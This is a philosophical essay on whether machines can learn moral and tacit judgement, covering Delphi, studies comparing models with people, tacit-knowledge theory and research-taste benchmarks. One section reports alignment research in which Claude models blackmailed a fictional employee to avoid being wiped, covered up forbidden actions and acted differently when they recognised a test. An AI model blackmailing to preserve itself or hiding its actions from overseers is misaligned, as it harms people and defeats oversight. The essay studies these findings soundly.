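Nobody had written Delphi a rule about bears with a list of exceptions, so these answers avoid the regress Dreyfus predicted for programmed machines. The last answer shows a difficulty with thick words, because Delphi called using a stolen mower rude. Most people would also disapprove, but a competent speaker wouldn't use that word.

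Delphi gave the correct verdict on 92.8% of the examples that the researchers had held back from training. GPT-3, a leading language model at the time that had not been trained on the collection, scored 60.2%. The held-back examples came from the same sources as the training examples, so the 92.8% measures how well Delphi matches the judgements in those sources. The public provided a rougher test of whether its judgement transfers to other cases by sending it more than four million queries.

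Many of Delphi's answers were surprisingly good, but small changes in wording could spoil them. The magazine Nautilus reported that Delphi labelled becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Users also got approving answers about genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy. Clauses about somebody's happiness probably tended to accompany harmless acts in the training examples, which would make them a surface cue much like the mention of money at funerals.

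Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) noticed in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Delphi also did not distinguish between different kinds of standards. Its answers included health advice (drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad") and a rule of one religion (a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee).

Talat and colleagues' main objection was that averaging verdicts is not moral judgement. A well-trained model of this kind can predict roughly how the people who supplied the data would answer a poll. But people form their ethics by arguing, and often by dissenting from what most of their neighbours accept. Jiang and colleagues had said that Delphi only describes people's judgements. Talat and colleagues replied that a system that tells someone "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. A description of a population can be expected to include conflicting verdicts, but a single adviser can't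 give all of them.

Combining verdicts raises a further problem. Suppose three mourners agree that the cousin owes the widow an apology if and only if he knew his remark would hurt and his own grief doesn't excuse him.

| | He knew it would hurt | Grief is no excuse | He owes an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brother | Yes | No | No |
| Neighbour | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

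The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each mourner's are consistent. A model that learned the majority's answers would output that the cousin knew, had no excuse and needn't apologise, a combination none of the three mourners believes. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the same problem affects a wide class of methods for combining answers question by question, not just majority voting. When Delphi's makers used crowd workers to check its answers, they took the majority of three.

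These objections count heavily against treating Delphi's output as moral advice, but less against the idea that a machine could learn moral judgement from people. Delphi learned mostly from verdicts given without arguments, while today's language models have also been trained on the arguments, including the ones that the majority lost.

### Comparing models with people

Some researchers have compared only the moral verdicts of language models and people. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. A high correlation is easier to reach when the scenarios range from the trivial to the appalling, because a system that could only sort them roughly by seriousness would do well. The averages also don't show how much people disagreed.

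Harder cases produced larger differences. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder put 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and more inclined to recommend doing nothing when good consequences conflicted with a moral rule. In a second study, most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. A model with this bias might tell the widow's brother not to speak to the cousin, but also tell him not to keep quiet if he asked about that instead. By comparing versions of models, the researchers traced this bias to the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

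Models have done better when people rate their explanations. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults read moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. After learning that a computer had written some of the evaluations, they could identify those at better than chance, perhaps because they seemed too good. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) made a more demanding comparison. In that study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times advice column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

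It is hard to tell from these ratings how good the models' judgement was, because participants read whole passages, which differed in their reasons, tone and polish as well as in their verdicts. If two passages condemn the same act, a difference in their ratings can only reflect how each explains it. Appiah writes for readers who enjoy a column, and may spend a paragraph on a complication that a survey participant would rather skip. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) reports that people's opinion of an AI's moral verdict depends partly on whether they already agreed with it, and partly on their attitude to AI in general.

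Researchers could test whether participants are rating the verdict or the prose by choosing dilemmas on which Appiah and the model disagree and having each defend both answers. If participants preferred the model's writing whichever answer it defended, they would be rating the prose. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well give better verdicts. They probably also write more persuasively, which makes the experiment more necessary.

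### Upbringing and the moral compass

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that language models have no moral compass because they had no upbringing. A parent shows a baby a rattle and calls it a rattle every time. Collins speculates that the baby learns from this that the world is stable and that there is a truth about it, and he regards this sense of truth as the first building block of morality. The baby acquires this sense in a small group whose members trust one another and keep most other voices out. He sees a parallel in research science, where a few people who meet face to face have to rely on one another's honest reports to establish that something new exists.

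A language model starts partway through a human upbringing, with written language, which children mostly meet at school. It is also trained on text from all kinds of people. A family with strange values usually remains isolated in ordinary life, but its members can attract a large following online, so the amount of text in favour of a value is a poor guide to its standing in society. Collins thinks a newborn who could read, and who had the internet instead of a family, wouldn't form a stable picture of the world either.

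Collins's evidence was ChatGPT's answer when he asked it who he was. It listed six books. One had a mistake in its title and the wrong date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered versions of books by other people. He writes that we might call ChatGPT a psychopath if it were human, but that its condition is worse because it doesn't know what truth is. He sees developers who train a model on raters' choices as surrogate parents acting after the fact. He calls this retrospective socialisation and doubts that it can replace real socialisation.

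The step from naming things to morality is the weakest part of this argument. Con artists also learned the names of things as babies, so learning them doesn't make a person moral. Writers also use these names very consistently, which is one reason models became fluent. Collins is more convincing about values, since a model has no parents to tell it whose opinions to disregard, though people often give each other that guidance online.

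If the argument is right, correcting a model after the fact should improve its behaviour in the situations the correction covered and have little effect elsewhere. Collins wrote that critics should make such claims boldly, because everyone learns something when the claims turn out to be wrong.

### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

An Anthropic test that bears on this prediction puts a model in a fictional dilemma, where it has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one scenario, the model is reading a company's email when it learns that an employee called Kyle is about to have the model wiped, and that Kyle is having an affair. Anthropic deliberately left the models no honest way to reach their goals, and found that they consistently chose to cause harm rather than fail.

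*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misbehaviour of Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to gaps in their training. Nearly all the training meant to make them behave well consisted of ordinary chat, and it didn't carry over to situations where a model could act by itself, for instance by sending an email. The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas of this kind.

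| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the model also reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| Conversations advising people on their own dilemmas | about zero |

About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in almost the same situation had surprisingly little effect. Choosing the examples with a reward model worked even less well. The researchers think this was probably because the preferences that model had learned from other kinds of cases were a poor guide to what was appropriate in this one.

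The advice conversations did not resemble the test. In them, a person would ask for help with, say, a tempting way round a rule, and Claude would give a thoughtful answer. The model never had to resist temptation itself in these conversations, but it learned to do so from about 1/28 as much text as the largest set of near-copies of the test. It also did best on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. Training the model to behave well in the near-copies reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had similar training, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

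In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction in which AIs behave admirably. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though many of the stories were just about difficult conversations.

This is good evidence against the prediction. Correction after the fact can carry over to a very different situation, even in a model that never had a family or a childhood. However, the methods that worked look more like an upbringing than the method that failed. Parents explain why some things are wrong and tell their children stories about people worth imitating, but few rely on drilling a child in 10,000 versions of one temptation.

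The result is weaker evidence that a model can learn morality from human verdicts, because Claude wrote the advice and then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. So the improvement depended on principles that people had put into words, and on a model that had already learned enough from human writing to apply them.

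The test also measures how a model acts more than whether it can recognise what is right. Almost everybody agrees that blackmail is wrong, and in one case a model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" before defending it. That model could apply the concept, so it doesn't fit Collins's picture of a machine that fails because it cannot tell right from wrong. It fits the everyday picture of a person who knows that something is wrong and does it anyway. Writing to a widow usually depends more on judgement, because the writer means well but has to work out what would be kind.

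Later experience at Anthropic was less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every new model since Opus 4.5, so a score near zero on fictional dilemmas is limited evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

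The two findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that moral training can transfer from advising others to acting oneself, and Lindsey warned against assuming that it has transferred anywhere else. The earlier work also contained hints of narrowness. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, perhaps because some of its scruples were tied to the Claude character rather than to the situation.

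It is also unclear whether models behave differently because they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave better when tested. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests helped show which model to prefer, but not how often it would misbehave.

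A loving upbringing doesn't guarantee that people who behave morally in one situation will do so in another either. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The children's honesty in one setting only weakly predicted their honesty in another.

### Inheriting a culture's prejudices

A machine could also learn a community's morality too well, because some thick words carry evaluations that the community later regrets. A century ago, most English speakers could have agreed about which behaviour was "unladylike", including behaviour they had never seen. A model that learned the word from them would pass every test of match and transfer while reproducing their prejudice. A model can also learn such attitudes from associations between words, even where nobody states them.

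Delphi inherited the outlook of a particular group. Talat and colleagues point out that its annotators were overwhelmingly white and lived in the United States, at least in the source collections that described them. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* reports that when researchers gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality, its answers tended to reflect the moral principles associated with its annotators' groups, despite some inconsistencies. This is a success if the goal is to capture people's judgement faithfully, which suggests that we want more than faithful capture.

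The usual reply is that a culture also hands down ways of criticising itself. When Frederick Douglass attacked slavery in his Fourth of July speech of 1852, he praised the principles of the Declaration of Independence and asked his audience why they did not extend to the slave. Anyone who had absorbed American culture at the time could have followed that argument, even if most of what they had absorbed supported slavery. Similarly, the widow's brother defended the cousin by appealing to the value the family already placed on looking after the dying.

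This reply works better for a model that learns from text than for one that learns only from verdicts. A table of verdicts from 1852 would record how many people approved of slavery but omit Douglass's reasons for opposing it, which a library from the same year would include. The library would also contain mistaken criticisms, such as complaints that the young had grown too tolerant, and counting how often each criticism appears doesn't show which ones were right. Separating a culture's values from its errors requires assumptions that the data don't supply.

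The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people revise their general principles when these clash with firm judgements about cases, and give up judgements, however popular, when these clash with principles they have better reason to keep. Delphi's makers acknowledged that it covered only the first half of this method, with judgements about cases coming from the crowd. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) later explored adding the second half by combining Delphi with explicit moral constraints. Claude also follows a version of the second half when it rewrites its own advice to fit a written constitution.

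Somebody has to choose the principles, however, and at present companies mostly do. Collins objects to leaving such decisions to the wealthy and the market, and he fears that people will gradually adopt the values of the machines they talk to. If that happened, later models would learn from people whose views earlier models had shaped, with fewer dissenters among them.

Researchers could test whether a model can criticise the culture it learned from or only repeat criticisms that people have already made. They could train a model only on writing from before a certain date and choose a practice that hardly anyone had attacked by then but that many people later condemned. Without hinting at the answer, they could ask the model to apply the principles of that period consistently. A model that only averaged its sources would defend the practice, while one that had learned to argue as Douglass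 did might start to object.

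## Is a model that gives the right verdicts exercising the same judgement?

A model that objected to a practice before people widely condemned it would be hard to dismiss as an average of its sources. Suppose another model does as well with tact. It agrees with the mourners about the eulogy, the bookmaker's wake and every other funeral described to it, including kinds absent from its training. Some philosophers would still deny that it judges as the mourners do, though they disagree about what it lacks. Their answers include the right internal structure, a stake in how things turn out, and the experience of finding a moment awkward.

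### Two systems with the same answers

Two systems could give identical verdicts on the same 1,000 remarks but reach them differently. One looks up each remark in a table of verdicts. The other estimates how much a remark will hurt the person who hears it, and classifies it as tactless if the estimate is high. Disabling the part of the second system that estimates hurt would change its verdicts on remarks about money, illness and wills, whereas altering an entry in the table would change the verdict on only one remark.

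In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies based his account of tacit knowledge on this difference. Budding explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that Davies wanted a category between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program like Cyc has explicit knowledge of a rule because its programmers wrote the rule down and the program retrieves it. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, and any system's answers fit many rules at once. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no statement of the rule, but the answers that follow the rule have a common cause inside the system.

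This helps with an old dispute about grammar. Noam Chomsky held that speakers tacitly know grammatical rules that they can't state. W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that, as with plus and quus, more than one set of rules fits what speakers say. On Davies's account, the inner causes determine which set guides them, and experimenters can look for those causes by interfering with the system.

Davies set three conditions. Under semantic description, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something, so that we can describe a pattern in them, such as that hurtful remarks get the verdict "tactless". Causal systematicity requires a single mechanism to take part in producing all the verdicts that fit the pattern. Finally, syntactic structure requires the inputs of one kind to share some property that brings this mechanism into play. (The word "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

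The common cause can still be a response to a surface cue. Budding describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark, because every picture of a horse in its training set had one. In that set, looking for the watermark picked out the same pictures as looking for a horse.

A model that copes with new kinds of case is less likely to be relying on a lookup table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies to everything anyone could say within a fixed time. The example is a good argument that sensible answers don't guarantee intelligence, but nobody could build the machine. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words there are about 10³⁷ strings of ten words. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, a table of ten-word remarks would need about 10¹⁹ entries, and more to take account of who was speaking to whom. More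 realistically, the model could use a patchwork of mechanisms, as some people may too: one for remarks about money, another for remarks about illness, and enough others to cover whatever the testers thought of.

Davies's conditions also don't require the mechanism to resemble anything in a person. Turner (2014), in his *Introduction* to *Understanding the Tacit*, attributes to Collins the similar point that a machine's ability to take a person's place doesn't show whether similar causes are at work in both.

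### What editing a model can show

Davies himself doubted that neural networks of the kind he knew could have tacit knowledge. A symbol in a conventional program is the same wherever it occurs, but a network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units that varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism.

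Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this is enough to make them tend to process similar inputs in similar ways. That seems reasonable, since no two of the widow's winces are identical either, and people still respond to them as winces.

Whether similar inputs pass through a common mechanism is an empirical question, and Budding relies mainly on an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restored the activity piece by piece to find which pieces brought the answer back. The important ones were mostly in the middle layers of the network. They then altered the weights in one of these layers so that the model would associate the tower with a different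 city. After an edit that moved it to Berlin, the model also gave the new answer when the question was reworded, and generated text in which someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. Changing one entry in a lookup table would not have changed the related answers as well.

But the edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases and sometimes changed unrelated answers, perhaps because the same units take part in many different tasks. More seriously, Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits worked about as well in places other than the ones the tracing had picked out. An edit therefore shows that a change in one place can alter a whole family of answers, but not that the model was using that place before the edit.

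Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and I agree. I would add only that the example used, the location of the Eiffel Tower, is highly explicit knowledge rather than tacit judgement.

Researchers could test tact more directly by finding internal activity that rises with hurtful remarks and turning it down. If the model then accepted hurtful remarks on every topic but still objected to a guest who answered his phone during the service, its verdicts on those remarks would probably have a common cause that corresponds to hurt. Researchers could also suppress the activity that goes with descriptions of lowered eyes and changes of subject. If the model's verdicts stayed the same, that would rule out the possibility that it relies only on how writers handle such scenes, which tests of its answers alone can't do.

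### Something at stake

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought a deeper problem with machines was that "computers don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on his essay *Understanding Natural Language*, retells his story of a friend whose tame white rat used to follow her around the campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded.

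German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "simple" or "stupid" and others to "bashful". Haugeland argued that to choose correctly, a translator has to appreciate that the woman was embarrassed. He thought only someone with a sense of self could do that, because embarrassment happens to people who care about their self-image and can have it damaged. He also thought ordinary language was full of such cases, so engineers couldn't deal with ordinary language first and leave them for later.

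*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* disputes this kind of argument. It argues that nobody has shown that understanding such involvement requires simulating the processes behind it, and that a system could in any case simulate the involvement without having it. For example, a nurse who stopped being embarrassed by bodies years ago can still tell which patients will be embarrassed. Haugeland's defenders can answer that she remembers what embarrassment is like.

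Language models are a harder case for them. Current models can translate the story with a word such as *verlegen*, which means embarrassed, and explain why people find it funny. Haugeland's own test was whether a machine given a text could answer the questions that competent people could answer after reading it. A model can pass that test on this story, perhaps by drawing on what embarrassed people have written, so a translator doesn't need a self to choose the right word. Haugeland could still be right about what understanding is, but his argument is no longer a reliable guide to what machines will fail to do.

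Functionalists would also contest the claim about understanding. They define a mental state by its causal role. Embarrassment, for instance, is the state that awkward exposure tends to cause and that makes people blush, apologise and avoid the witnesses. Anything with a state in that role would be embarrassed, whatever it was made of. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, Sloman argued that suitably programmed computers can understand the symbols they use. He thought disputes about whether they *really* understand were about definitions, although an ethical question would remain.

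Even under functionalism, a model doesn't easily qualify as exercising the same judgement. Correct answers about embarrassment are only a small part of the role, so a functionalist has as much reason as Davies to look inside the system. The role also extends over time, as when the woman with the rat might take a different route across the campus the next day. A model that answers a question about her and then turns to an unrelated task has nothing comparable, unless its developers give it a lasting memory and something to protect. They may have good reasons not to, since Claude resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas that gave it something to protect.

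People who judge also have to answer for their verdicts, as the aunt does to the brother, and Rouse considers this part of what makes something a practice. In his Vienna master's thesis, *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, Thalmann (2026) argues that continuing to learn from selected data doesn't make a network answerable. He thinks the competence belongs mainly to the people and institutions that train, check and correct the network.

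If a user tells a chatbot that its letter of condolence was clumsy, it will apologise and write another, but it has no standing in the family to lose. If a cousin sends the widow the clumsy letter, she will blame him, and he can't excuse himself by saying that a machine wrote it.

This matters a great deal for who takes responsibility, but less clearly for the ability to judge. Suppose one of the mourners is emigrating the next morning and will never see the others again. Nobody will hold her to account for what she thinks of the cousin's remark, yet she can tell that it was tactless. Rouse could reply that it would still be *appropriate* to hold her to account, and that she learned to judge among people who did. The first point is a difference between her and a machine, but it does not imply that her verdict is any better. The second is about how people acquire the ability, and a machine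 may acquire it differently.

### Does the judge have to find it awkward?

Phenomenologists, philosophers who study how things appear in experience, reject the idea that a mourner first registers some neutral facts and then attaches a verdict to them. When the cousin speaks, the people around the widow don't observe a sentence and a silence and infer that the moment is awkward. They find it awkward at once, and feel a pull to look away or change the subject. On this view, the awkwardness is the way the scene appears to someone involved in it. A system without experience would have only a description that other people's experience had produced. (Dreyfus's claims about the body belong to the same tradition.)

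Thalmann reaches a similar conclusion using Polanyi's idea of "indwelling", which means relying on clues as if they were parts of one's own body, as the man in the dark relies on his stick. Thalmann grants that networks have a thin kind of know-how, since they perform well in the areas they were trained on. But he argues that they lack indwelling, are not vulnerable to anything, and combine clues by mathematical optimisation without meaning anything by it. He also warns against treating a network's knowledge as tacit merely because people can't read it. This warning is useful because things that have no knowledge, such as the weather, can also be hard to read.

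Lowney is more impressed by the resemblance between neural networks and tacit knowing. He finds strong similarities in their structure, and thinks that networks mimic the way bodily knowledge, in people and many animals, is directed at things in the world.

The main argument against requiring experience is that much tacit judgement happens without it. The subjects in the shock experiment responded to syllables they couldn't identify. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can guess where a light is in that area far more accurately than chance. If people can tell things apart without being aware of them, perhaps a machine can judge without being aware of anything.

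These examples prove less than they seem to. A phenomenologist can accept that the mourners are unaware of most of the clues, because her claim is about the resulting awkwardness, which they do notice. The patients with brain damage usually have to be persuaded to guess, whereas the mourners looked at their plates without being asked. Experience may be what makes people act on a judgement unprompted.

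Verdicts that people reach without feeling awkward are better counterexamples. Someone may realise only on the train home that a remark was tactless. A columnist who answers letters about etiquette can judge the hundredth one without feeling awkward. The feeling therefore doesn't have to accompany each verdict, but a person might need to have felt it at some point to learn what the word "awkward" applies to. The research on blind people and colour gives some reason to doubt this, since blind adults make much the same inferences about colour as sighted people do. They still don't see colours, though, and a model that judged every remark correctly might similarly lack something that the mourners have.

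There is no generally accepted test for whether a machine has experience. If judging requires experience, then a model's agreement with people, however extensive, can't establish that it judges, because a model with experience and one without it could give the same verdicts on every case. This limits the requirement's practical use, but isn't a reason to reject it.

### Agreement and success

In some fields, judgement can be assessed by its eventual results as well as by agreement with people, and a machine can then do better than the people it learned from. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. They set eight open-ended problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second model, the same in every test, wrote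 the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful processor. The researchers also recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and took the best human attempt as the standard.

They measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

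If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost about $280 each on average, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's. The score depended on how well the resulting systems performed, so the model gained nothing by choosing experiments that an expert would have liked.

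The models also worked differently from the experts, so their judgement about experiments, though good, wasn't quite the same. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run to check. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people typically changed one thing at a time. The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant, but Opus 5.5 still came out ahead overall.

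Each problem came with a clear score and quick feedback, which suits machines. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts they compared it with had known the scoring method. Still, a mourner's position is more like the version without the scoring method, since nobody scores the cousin after each remark. The test also didn't cover choosing which problems are worth solving.

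*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead measured how often models agreed with experienced researchers. The researchers rated proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores were well apart, and estimated that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did little better than guessing, although it had roughly matched the best experts on those four problems when it knew the scoring method.

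The two tests cover different kinds of research, and with 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But the contrast shows why it matters how correct answers are defined in a test. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so we don't know who was right when a model and the researchers disagreed.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined whether disagreement was a sign of poor judgement. They gave language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them and compared these with the papers people published in those areas in 2026. The proposals matched the new papers' citations only about 26% as well as the new papers matched one another's, and for ideas the figure was 18%. The models often identified the same problems as people but seldom proposed the same concrete approaches.

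When experts rated models' proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, the proposals that resembled no human paper were rated lowest. This suggests that most of them were weaker ideas rather than good ones the field had missed, unless the experts were marking down what was unfamiliar. Many of the models were small and inexpensive, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems.

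### When the difference matters

A laboratory that wants better experiments has little reason to care whether a model chooses them as a person would. It has more reason to care when people supervise the model, because supervisors tend to look for the mistakes a colleague would make. A supervisor used to experts who measure the variation between runs might not think to check whether Fable had measured it.

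With tact, success is much harder to separate from what people accept. A model can't outdo the mourners as Opus 5.5 outdid the experts, except by avoiding lapses that the mourners would themselves recognise. Someone who only wants to avoid hurting a widow can still rely on a model whose verdicts have proved dependable, whatever goes on inside it. The basis of those verdicts becomes important when customs change or the family is unusual, since a model that judges on a different basis from the mourners may then reach a different verdict. The basis is also essential to a psychologist who wants to use the model to study how mourners judge.

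Answerability matters most when somebody could lose a job or a university place because of a verdict. That person may reasonably want someone who can explain the decision, reconsider it and take the blame if it was wrong. A model could recommend a verdict, but an official would have to examine it and adopt it as her own.

Concern matters when it is part of what people want from one another. A widow who reads a letter of condolence usually hopes that the friend who signed it thought about her husband and worried about saying the wrong thing. If she learns that a model wrote it, she may think less of the letter even if she still finds the wording right.
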